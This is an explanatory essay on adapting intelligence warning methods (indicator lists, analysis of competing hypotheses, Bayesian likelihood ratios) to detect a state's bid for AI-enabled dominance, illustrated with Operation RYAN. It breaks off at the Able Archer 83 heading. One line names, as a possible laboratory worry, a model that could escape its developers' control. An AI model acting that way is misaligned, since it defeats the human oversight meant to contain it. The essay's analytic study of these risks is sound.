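# Indications and warning for AI: telling a bid for dominance from ordinary progress

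## What is a bid for AI dominance, and how would warning analysts look for one?

Indications and warning is intelligence work that tries to detect a rival's preparations for a hostile act. Analysts list in advance the steps the rival would have to take, then watch for signs of them. American agencies developed the method in the late 1940s to warn of a Soviet attack. It may also help detect a bid for AI dominance, in which a state tries to use artificial intelligence (AI) to gain lasting power over all others. Outside analysts would look for government control of AI laboratories, secrecy, tighter security and computing power held back from customers. Each of these also has innocent explanations, which makes a bid hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

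A dominance bid is a deliberate effort by a state, or by a company with state backing, to use AI to gain power over rivals that they could not resist or reverse. Ordinary progress is AI development driven by commerce, science, routine defence or safety, without that aim. A company can move very quickly, or a government can spend enormous sums, without making a bid.

### Decisive strategic advantage

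A bid for dominance seeks what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position indefinitely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in 2014, with complete world domination as the test. Meeting that test takes more than the power to do terrible damage. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require a position that no existing or future attack could threaten. A state that can destroy its rivals' cities but cannot stop them from destroying its own does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

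Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, separate two grades of military superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence in place; a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's critical infrastructure might provide it. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well and leave rivals subject to the holder's will. Only the monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense. (The same paper proposes that states deter such bids by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.)

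No existing weapon offers a monopoly of this kind against a major nuclear power, so a bidder would have to invent a way to get one before anyone could respond. This is why analysts are interested in automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the version that needs no humans "intelligence recursion". In their example, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace and its owner runs 10,000 copies, which nominally equals the labour of a million researchers. Progress would not speed up in proportion, but even a tenfold gain would compress a decade of AI development into a year. A rival who began that year twelve months behind, and kept to the old pace, would finish it ten years behind. If the process led to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, the owner could then speed up every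 other kind of military research.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first developer gains a decisive military advantage only if the leap in AI capability is extremely rapid. If AI improved military power gradually, as electricity did, other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity. If everyone could see early on that a project would end in dominance, they could interfere before it succeeded. The paper adds that the new technology must also defeat nuclear retaliation, which is the condition specialists dispute.

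### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Much AI policy thinking simply assumes that a sufficient lead would bring world domination, as Pimpale observes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Formal models of the race sometimes do the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) as absolutely dominant, provided that it keeps the system under control. The paper's own comparison with a nuclear standoff shows how much rests on that premise. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the destruction that follows if it fails, and I the investment the strike requires. The strike is worth making only if the prize exceeds

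V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, in arbitrary units, the prize must exceed 1,020 when the chance of success is even. With a 99 per cent chance it need only exceed about 20, and as π approaches zero no prize is large enough. The paper removes this deterrent from the AI race by assuming that the loser cannot retaliate. If the loser has nuclear weapons, the question is whether AI could push π close to one.

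Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that a lead in AI would let one state dominate a nuclear-armed rival. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, they noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on anything Russia cares enough about. To change that, a state would have to destroy a rival's entire nuclear arsenal at once, cut the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop the missiles that survived an attack.

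AI could help with each of these, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that none is likely to succeed. A single submarine that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads. A country can hide mobile launchers under netting or among decoys without being good at AI. The United States is discussing a missile defence that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still could not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres down. Cyberattack on the command networks is the most uncertain route, but an attacker could not rehearse it on the real networks because the rehearsal might look like the start of a war. The two analysts make one large exception for a very fast takeoff in AI capability, which could change their conclusion.

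Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues on the other side that expense rather than physics has protected nuclear arsenals. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender must spend to stop them. If automated engineering cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the laggard's missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the cost advantage. The leader could also afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, and underwater drones to follow them. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

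The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. A tenfold cut would only make the $10 million interceptor cost the same as the missile, while the reversal in Pimpale's example requires a hundredfold cut. Even a tenfold cut is uncertain. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and overheads make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. Eliminating both would lower costs two- or threefold, and the rest of the cut would have to come from production and components. Pimpale has some evidence, though more limited, that components could get much cheaper. For example, a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

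Still, the sceptics' case depends on the defender having time to respond, and strategic forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031, though simpler defences such as netting and decoys can be put in place faster. The sceptics seem right about a lead that builds up over years, but their case looks much weaker for one that opens in months.

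An analyst can look for a bid without settling this, because leaders can attempt something that would fail. Both they and their rivals will act on what they believe about its chances. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the impression that an adversary can locate one's nuclear forces might be enough to undermine deterrence.

### Leads and crash programmes

A bid is easy to confuse with a fast commercial lead, where a company builds the best models because customers and investors reward it for doing so. Governments may support this. Katzke and Futerman described the dominant American position in late 2024 as wanting to stay ahead of China in technology generally, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence.

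The other is a crash programme, which a government starts for fear that someone else will get there first. From outside, this would look much like a bid, with the same urgency and probably the same secrecy. Proposals for such programmes are hard to classify even when they are public. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a plan for strategic monopoly. Katzke and Futerman call the argument for racing defensive, because its advocates want to stop an adversary from dominating first.

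In Katzke and Futerman's model, frightened states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. This suggests a way, at least in principle, to tell a crash programme from a bid for dominance. A state would stop a crash programme if it could be sure that its rival had stopped, but it would continue a bid. A frightened government is also making a bid if it concludes that it will be safe only when nobody can ever challenge it, and acts on that conclusion.

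### How warning analysts work

Much of what outsiders know about warning intelligence comes from Cynthia Grabo. US Army intelligence recruited her shortly after Pearl Harbor, and she specialised in warning from 1949 until she retired. Her classified handbook appeared in three volumes between 1972 and 1974. The public knows it through a condensed version, *Anticipating Surprise* (2002).

American officials learned from Pearl Harbor that a war could begin without a declaration or the usual preliminaries. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) traces the first organised response to the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, when small groups of analysts began informally listing the things a state might do before attacking. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* describes one early network, the "Check List" officers, who met to consider Soviet intentions. By January 1950 the Army thought this inadequate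 and wanted a proper watch committee. Officials were still negotiating its charter when North Korea invaded the South that June.

Within weeks an interagency group was meeting every week. It became the Watch Committee, which lasted until 1975 and had a full-time staff, the National Indications Center, for most of that time. An internal CIA paper, *The Watch Committee*, complained that the center worked more as a committee secretariat than as a warning center, and that some information reached it only through unofficial channels. After 1975 the job passed to a national intelligence officer for warning. The director of national intelligence abolished that post in 2011, according to Kimmelman (2017), in *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence*. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found little agreement inside the American intelligence agencies even on what "warning"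 means.

The distinction between indicators and indications has held up well. An indicator is a step, listed in advance, that analysts would expect a rival to take if it were preparing the feared action. An indication is evidence that a listed step may be under way. For example, "recalls reservists" is an indicator, and an agent's report of reservists boarding trains on Tuesday is an indication of it. The evidence can be a photograph, a rumour, or the absence of something normally present.

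Analysts build a list by starting from the feared act and working backwards. An army that means to attack must at least supply its troops, move or alert them, and give the order. Analysts then break each step into parts small enough to observe, so "mobilization of manpower" may become a dozen items. Grabo names three sources for the items: logic and long precedent, the rival's known doctrine, and its behaviour in a recent crisis. She especially valued the last, and American analysts refined their lists for the Soviet Union after watching the preparations for the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

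The same reasoning works for AI, at least in theory. A state relying on automated research would need many chips and the electricity to run them. It would have to reserve much of that capacity for research, keep the resulting models away from rivals, guard the effort against sabotage and eventually turn the results into a means of coercion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University has proposed a "watchboard" of roughly this sort for Chinese AI.

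Grabo thought indicator lists had limited value. Even a major mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the items on a full list, and intelligence services will see only some of those. In her words, "the mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning." She put more faith in a chronology, which arranges every odd event by the date it happened rather than the date it was reported, so that preparations begun at the same time appear together.

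By her account, analysts once sorted indicators into long-range and short-range, but gave this up because real preparations did not fit the categories. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, for example, had mobilised and moved to the border in early May. Analysts also stopped using some very slow preparations as indicators, because a programme to build submarines, say, reveals little about whether a war is coming. This is a problem for AI, since most of the visible steps in a bid, such as building data centres or buying chips, would be similarly slow.

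### Capability and intention

Under an old military rule, commanders should judge what the enemy can do and not guess what it intends to do. Grabo accepted this rule for field commanders but not for national governments, which will always want to know what is going to happen. She also denied that judging capability is separate from judging intention. States do not normally pay for a huge build-up of force without expecting to use it, so an extraordinary build-up is often the best evidence of intention. In the spring of 1944, the German command could tell without a spy in London that an invasion was coming, because it could see an enormous army assembling across the Channel.

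That inference works because massed divisions have few peacetime uses. It is much weaker for AI, where the build-up also serves paying customers, so an analyst needs separate evidence of purpose. A bid for dominance requires both capability and intention, and capability alone is ordinary progress. But evidence of purpose is mostly political, and Grabo thought political signs the least reliable kind because they are hard to measure and easy to fake, and because a state can prepare to attack while showing almost none of them.

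The practical substitute is to test each sign against a fixed set of rival explanations. Suppose a laboratory with close government ties stops releasing its strongest model. There are five broad reasons why it might:

- Commercial competition: the company earns more by using the model itself, or does not want competitors to copy it.
- Protection against theft or attack: it expects foreign spies or criminals to go after the model.
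- Safety caution: it fears that the model could help someone build a weapon, or could escape its developers' control.
- A crash programme from fear of falling behind: the government has drawn the model into an urgent effort to keep up with a rival.
- A dominance bid: the government wants the model for a programme meant to put it permanently beyond challenge.

More than one of these can be true at once. The withheld model is evidence of a bid only to the extent that withholding it is more likely if there is a bid than if there is none. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio.

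A bid for AI dominance is in several respects harder to warn of than an invasion. Nobody has ever made one, so analysts cannot study how a rival behaved last time, which was a source Grabo prized. An invasion ends at a border or a capital, but nobody agrees on what level of AI would be decisive, or whether any level would. Private firms do most AI development for their own reasons, and their plans may differ from their government's. The same chips and data centres can serve a chatbot, a drug company or a weapons laboratory. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would stand apart from the rest of the economy. That seems plausible for a state project with its own compound and staff, but it is doubtful for a bid that a government ran inside a commercial laboratory, on machines that also serve the public.

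## What makes a sign diagnostic?

A sign is diagnostic if it helps an analyst choose between explanations. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) gives the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor decide which illness the patient has, because so many illnesses cause fever. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well may have no diagnostic value, however much of it there is.

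Tighter security at an AI laboratory does not help an analyst tell a government's bid for dominance from a company's reaction to catching a spy, because either would lead to more guards and background checks. It is evidence that somebody thinks the laboratory is worth protecting, which counts against some other explanations.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer thought that analysts usually begin with the answer they find most likely and look for evidence that supports it. They find plenty, but do not notice that most of it would support other answers too. Heuer's remedy is to weigh the possible explanations against one another. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out this method, usually called ACH, in eight steps.

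The analyst first lists every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds, and then lists the evidence, including the analyst's own assumptions and anything that should have happened but has not. The analyst then makes a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Working across one row at a time, the analyst marks whether that piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. If every mark in a row is the same, the analyst can drop the row.

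The analyst works down the columns only after this, judging each hypothesis as a whole and looking mainly for evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and names future events that would change the conclusion.

Heuer illustrates the matrix with invented evidence on a real question, whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein that he would not retaliate is useless because he might say so whatever he intended. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are useful because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

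The emphasis on disproof comes from science. Any amount of evidence can be consistent with a false hypothesis, while one solid contradiction may be enough to reject it, so Heuer ranks hypotheses by how little evidence there is against them. This works less well for the hypothesis that a government is bidding for dominance, because very little evidence would contradict it. Even if a laboratory releases a powerful model to the public, its government may still be keeping a better one.

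A matrix of ticks and crosses also loses information. Suppose a sign is very likely if there is a bid and fairly likely if there is not. It gets a tick in both columns, so the analyst discards it, even though it is weak evidence of a bid. For such cases, Heuer suggests writing in each cell how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. The analyst can then use these probabilities in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

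### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 2 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 49, since there are two chances in a hundred that the claim is true and 98 that it is false. After seeing a sign, the analyst multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(sign if there is a bid) / P(sign if there is no bid)

The prior odds express the base rate, or how probable a bid seemed before the sign appeared. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. The figures that follow are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

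If the base rate of bids for dominance is 2 per cent, and a common sign appears in 90 per cent of bids and 60 per cent of innocent cases, the sign's likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. Observing it raises the odds of a bid from 1:49 to 1.5:49, and the probability from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent.

A rare sign might appear in 30 per cent of bids but only 1 per cent of innocent cases. Its ratio is 30, and seeing it raises the probability of a bid to about 38 per cent. An analyst who asked only whether a sign is what a bid would look like would prefer the common sign, but the rare one is far better evidence because it seldom appears in innocent cases.

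The order reverses when the signs are absent, and the common sign becomes the more informative one. The rare sign is absent from 70 per cent of bids and 99 per cent of innocent cases, so its absence has a ratio of about 0.71 and lowers the estimate only to 1.4 per cent. The common sign is absent from 10 per cent of bids and 40 per cent of innocent cases, so its absence has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers the estimate to about 0.5 per cent. Doctors choose tests in a similar way. MUSM Libraries' *Evaluating a DIFFERENTIAL DIAGNOSIS article*, a medical school's guide, advises confirming the leading diagnosis with a test that is rarely positive in healthy people, and excluding the alternatives with a test that is rarely negative in people who have them.

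A missing sign is informative only to the extent that the analyst would have seen it had it been there. If analysts notice the common sign only half the time it appears, whether or not there is a bid, failing to see it lowers the estimate to 1.6 per cent instead of 0.5. Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests of 1998. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon, but there might have been none to report even if India planned to test and was hiding its preparations. Heuer advises analysts to ask, before writing that there is no evidence of something, whether they would see any if it were true.

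### What the innocent average hides

The 60 per cent figure for innocent cases is an average over several quite different situations. Suppose the sign is tighter security, and that each of the five rival explanations stands for a laboratory's main motive, so that only one can be true. These invented figures would produce the same average:

| Main explanation | Probability before the sign | Chance of the sign if true | Probability after the sign |
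|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial competition | 49% | 40% | 32% |
| Protection against theft or attack | 19.6% | 95% | 31% |
| Safety caution | 14.7% | 50% | 12% |
| Crash programme | 14.7% | 90% | 22% |
| Dominance bid | 2% | 90% | 3% |

Observing the sign changes the probabilities in this table considerably, but the bid accounts for little of the change. Ordinary commerce becomes less likely and fear of theft much more likely. The sign doesn't help distinguish a crash programme from a bid, because each would produce it 90 per cent of the time. The crash programme remains about seven times as likely as the bid, and an analyst would need a different sign to tell them apart.

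The average also changes with circumstances. After a well-publicised theft, nearly every laboratory might tighten its security. If the figure for innocent cases rose to 90 per cent, the ratio would fall to one and the sign would become useless, even though the guards and locks looked the same as before.

### Unreliable reports

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows for certain whether the sign is present. In practice, analysts have only indications that it is, and these may be wrong. Heuer observed that people tend to either accept or reject a doubtful report completely, so they treat a report they are 70 or 80 per cent sure of as certain.

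Reporting errors matter most for rare signs. Suppose a source reports the rare sign 90 per cent of the time when present, and mistakenly reports it 5 per cent of the time when absent. The analyst would receive a report in 30.5 per cent of bids and in almost 6 per cent of innocent cases. The likelihood ratio drops from 30 to about 5, and the probability of a bid after a report drops from 38 per cent to a little under 10 per cent.

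Mistaken reports cause nearly all the loss in a sign's diagnostic value. If a sign appears in one innocent case in a hundred, a source that is wrong five times in a hundred will report it falsely more often than correctly among innocent cases. For a rare sign, a second source that could not have made the same mistake may therefore be more valuable than a second sign.

### Signs that share a cause

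Warning analysts seldom have only one sign. Suppose they have four common ones: a laboratory adds guards, vets its staff, stops publishing research and keeps its newest model off the market. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the signs are independent, the analysts can multiply the four ratios to get about 5.1, which raises the probability of a bid from 2 per cent to 9.4 per cent.

The signs are independent if, among bids and among innocent cases taken separately, seeing one sign makes the others no more likely. These four probably aren't independent, since a company that has just discovered a spy may take all four steps in the same month. If the four always occurred together, the analyst would see the whole set in 90 per cent of bids and 60 per cent of innocent cases. The ratio for the set would still be 1.5, and the correct probability of a bid would still be about 3 per cent.

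The general rule is to ask how much each sign adds to the ones before it:

combined ratio = ratio for sign 1 × ratio for sign 2 given sign 1 × ratio for sign 3 given signs 1 and 2, and so on

If each later sign had a ratio of 1.1 once the analyst knew of the earlier ones, the combined ratio would be about 2 and the estimate would be 3.9 per cent. That is higher than the estimate from one sign, but much lower than the estimate from four independent signs.

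Heuer warned more generally that people trust consistent evidence, but it may be consistent only because it is redundant, in which case many reports may be worth no more than one. The matrix does little to prevent this mistake, since it gives each item its own row whether or not the items have a common cause. *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* proposes combining ACH with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events affect one another. The spy scare would appear once in such a diagram, with arrows to the four steps it caused.

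Dependence between signs can also make a group of them stronger evidence than their separate ratios suggest. Many companies become secretive and some turn customers away, but it might be very unusual for a successful company to do both without a commercial reason. If so, the pair would be more diagnostic than either sign alone. An analyst therefore has to consider why the signs might occur together rather than just count them.

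### How likely is likely enough?

A government that receives a warning can make two mistakes. It can act on a false alarm, at a cost F, or it can miss a real bid, at a cost M. Let p be the probability of a bid, and assume for now that preventive action always works and costs nothing extra when the bid is real. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it does harm only if there was no bid. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

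act if p > F / (F + M)

If a missed warning does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the government should act when the probability of a bid for dominance exceeds 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. In the example of the laboratory with four signs, an analyst who treats the signs as independent reports a probability of 9.4 per cent, so the government acts. An analyst who sees that the signs share a cause reports about 3 per cent, and it does not. Both analysts use the same evidence, base rate and threshold, so the government acts only because the first analyst wrongly assumed independence.

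The threshold depends heavily on how harmful each kind of error would be. If acting on a false alarm could start a war as bad as the domination it was meant to prevent, F equals M and the threshold is 50 per cent. If a missed warning is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is about 1 per cent, which is below the 2 per cent base rate, so action would be justified before any sign had appeared. Someone who describes a rival's dominance as an almost unlimited loss has in effect already decided to act, so watching for signs makes little difference.

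Action does not always work, and whether sabotage could stop an AI programme is disputed. If action succeeds with probability s, M in the formula becomes s × M. If a missed warning is ten times as harmful as a false alarm and action has an even chance of success, the threshold rises from 9.1 to 16.7 per cent.

*Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings succeed by degrees, depending on whether analysts understand the threat in time, whether the warning reaches the right people, and whether those people are willing to listen. A government can also respond without taking preventive action, for example by collecting more intelligence or dispersing its own forces. Some responses are riskier or more expensive than others, so they require a higher probability of a threat to justify them. A 3 per cent probability could easily justify collecting more intelligence without justifying sabotage.

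Analysts may set a different threshold for warning than the government would, because errors have different consequences for them. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) lists fear of crying wolf, of being wrong and of annoying superiors among the obstacles to warning. An analyst who doesn't report a 10 per cent risk because it will probably come to nothing has decided for the government that the risk isn't worth acting on.

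### Where would the numbers come from?

A doctor can look up how often a test is positive in people with and without a disease, because researchers have tested many of both. No such record exists for bids for AI dominance, so analysts have to estimate how often a sign would accompany a bid by reasoning about what a bid would require, or by drawing on loose analogies such as secret weapons programmes.

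The figures for innocent cases are a little easier to estimate. Analysts can count how many AI companies have tightened security or withheld a model, if they assume that none of those companies was part of a bid. But there are too few leading laboratories to tell whether a rare sign appears in 1 per cent of innocent cases or in 3. At 3 per cent, the rare sign's ratio is 10 instead of 30, and seeing it puts the probability of a bid at 17 per cent instead of 38.

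The base rate is harder still. Somebody who agrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that AI is unlikely to defeat a nuclear deterrent might think that few governments would try, while somebody who expects a sudden leap in AI capability might think an attempt quite likely. The same evidence leaves them in very different places:

| Base rate | One common sign | Four common signs, treated as independent | One rare sign | Rare sign absent |
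|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 9.4% | 38% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 14% | 36% | 77% | 7.3% |

With a threshold of 9.1 per cent, an observer who starts at 10 per cent would act on one common sign, or on no sign at all, while one who starts at 0.5 per cent would not act even after wrongly multiplying four common signs together. Only the rare sign takes all three observers over the threshold, which is a good reason to look for signs of that kind. The spread between observers also suggests that two governments, or two advisers to the same government, could argue for months about what the evidence means when they really disagree about what they believed before they saw it.

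So an exact figure such as 9.4 per cent deserves little trust. The arithmetic is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. If raising the base rate from 1 to 3 per cent changes the conclusion, the analyst needs a better estimate of it, but if the conclusion holds across every plausible base rate, the dispute about base rates can be left unresolved for now.

### Do structured methods improve judgement?

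American and British intelligence agencies have taught ACH widely, despite rather little evidence that it works. Some early results were favourable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found it significantly better. Later experiments have been less encouraging.

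*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports one of the most detailed tests of the method, known as ACH. Fifty analysts at a British intelligence organisation took part, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, received a half-day's training in ACH and instructions to use it. The others worked however they liked.

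The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the local population. The analysts also had 12 clues, such as the man's language and whether he had a job, and knew how common each was in every tribe. Bayes' rule, with the clues treated as independent, gave a 46 per cent chance that he came from the tribe with 30 per cent of the population. The largest tribe came second, at 31 per cent.

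ACH made almost no difference to accuracy. Of the analysts trained to use it, 36 per cent picked the right tribe, compared with 33 per cent of the untrained analysts and the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The trained analysts were more likely to consider how diagnostic the clues were (80 per cent did so to some extent, against 32 per cent of the untrained), but less likely to use the base rates (12 per cent against 52 per cent). ACH has no step for base rates, so the training may have led analysts to ignore information they would otherwise have used.

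Most of the trained analysts did not follow the method. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes by the evidence against them, as ACH requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix.

The same analysts estimated the probability of each tribe separately. Each analyst's four answers should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 154 per cent in the untrained group and 177 per cent in the ACH group, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting each person's answers to total 100 per cent helped more than the training did, removing about a third of the average error. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61 per cent.

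The puzzle supplied every hypothesis, and every clue was reliable. Dhami and colleagues reasonably argue that ACH should have been easier to apply to such a task than to real intelligence work, where evidence is ambiguous and sometimes false. But the puzzle could not test one of Heuer's main aims, which was to make analysts consider possibilities they would otherwise miss. Nearly everyone in both groups listed all four tribes, because the instructions named them. In warning work, the true hypothesis may be one that nobody has written down.

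Other experiments have had problems too. Dhami and colleagues point to one with 24 participants, in which ACH reduced the tendency to favour an initial belief among people with no experience of analysis, but not among those with some. Another used nine groups of three students, all using a version of ACH, so there was no control group. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found six experiments in all. It concluded that the method as a whole has little or no benefit for judgement and may do harm, though parts of it might help, and advised agencies not to make it compulsory.

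Training in probability has a better record. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored. Less than an hour of training in how to avoid common errors improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over an untrained group, as measured by the Brier score, which reflects how far the forecasters' probabilities were from what happened. Practice also helped. But tournament forecasters answer many questions and find out whether they were right. An analyst watching for a bid for AI dominance may have only one case and no earlier results to learn from.

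## What happened when states watched for hidden preparations in the past?

Nobody has yet bid for AI dominance, but states have often watched one another for other kinds of hidden preparation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union looked for signs of a nuclear attack that nobody was planning, and in 2002 American intelligence saw signs of an Iraqi nuclear programme that did not exist. But in 1942 a Soviet physicist correctly guessed that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb, and in late 2021 American and British analysts correctly concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. These four cases are famous because of how they ended, so an analyst cannot use them to estimate how often a given sign is right. They do help explain why some signs were much better evidence than others.

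### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, told a closed meeting of its senior officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He announced an operation called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect a surprise attack in advance. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* quotes a secret speech in which Andropov made it the KGB's main objective "not to miss" American preparations for nuclear war. Officers with that objective have little reason to avoid false alarms.

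Historians are unsure exactly what prompted the operation. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, points to American aircraft that had begun flying straight at Soviet airspace three months earlier and turning away at the last minute. Soviet leaders also remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941. By February 1983 they were also worried about the Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to put in West Germany. The KGB calculated that a launch from American soil would leave about 20 minutes to react, but that these missiles could hit targets in the Soviet Union within four to six minutes, so warning would have to come before the launch.

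The KGB sent its foreign stations their first instructions in November 1981 and a more urgent set in February 1983. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), officers in London had to learn the routines of British officials, watch for changes in the number of lights on in buildings at night, and follow the price of blood at donor centres (British donors are not paid).

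The full list was much longer. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) covers politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Its entries include a crowded car park at the White House, officials working on Sundays, former presidents arriving in Washington, a campaign for blood donors, the closure of large museums and the mass slaughter of livestock. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, based its own monitoring on this list. According to the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), the catalogue had 292 indicators by then, and East German intelligence could monitor 226 of them at least partly.

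Most of these things can happen for ordinary reasons, and on a list this long some nearly always will. If each of the 226 had a 3 per cent chance of appearing in a normal month, about seven would appear in an average month. If they were also independent, a month with none would occur about once in 80 years. An officer who expected an attack would therefore nearly always have something to report.

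Some indicators were almost certain to appear. In 1986, the Stasi proposed adding both an increase and a decrease in travel between West Germany and West Berlin to the list of indicators. Normal activity at a Western intelligence service also counted as suspicious if other events should have made the service busier.

The catalogue is inconsistent about innocent explanations. One entry counts unusual activity at a NATO headquarters as a sign only if no large exercise explains it, but another treats exercises as a pretext for keeping troops ready. If any exercise might be a pretext, an exercise can never count as evidence against an attack. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe a similar case in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Soviet and East German agents inside NATO headquarters knew its plans for detecting an attack by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The two countries' intelligence services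 decided that the same arrangements could serve an attack, although they might have read them as a sign that NATO was on the defensive.

*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a visit in August 1984 by Major General Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence. Shapkin wanted the list of indicators to include only steps that a surprise attack would require, and warned against being deceived by the many Western measures that might seem to fit. He also said the list might miss a real attack, because about a third of American nuclear forces were always ready for combat and the United States could strike without taking many of the listed steps. He therefore thought it more important to obtain documents revealing the decision to attack, and would fall back on indicators where that was impossible.

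The KGB had by then earmarked 300 posts for RYAN, 50 of them for a new division that would monitor the indicators and coordinate the work. But in 1986 the Stasi was still planning to choose its "key indicators". Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that either service ever ranked the items or decided how many would amount to a warning. According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), the Soviet Union did have a computer model that weighted 40,000 military, political and economic factors, including reports from agents. Its most striking result, that Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power by 1984, was a reason to feel vulnerable but hardly evidence that an attack was coming.

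The reports were also unreliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later described a "vicious spiral" in which his colleagues doubted that an attack was coming but sent the alarming information Moscow had asked for, because contradicting Moscow would hurt their standing. The information alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more. If officers would send a report whether or not they believed it, the report is not evidence of an attack, even when many stations send one.

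Much of the public evidence for this spiral comes from Gordievsky, but the archives suggest that Soviet leaders were less credulous. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough military superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting. He suspected something like a bid for dominance, while the operation he had just founded was meant to detect an attack. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told colleagues in May 1983 that the United States would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason.

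The last chairman of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, said that RYAN amounted to regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. A KGB report for May 1988 similarly found American and NATO activity "essentially of ordinary character". The long list of weak signs seems to have sustained Soviet leaders' existing fear of an attack without convincing them that one was imminent.

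### Able Archer 83

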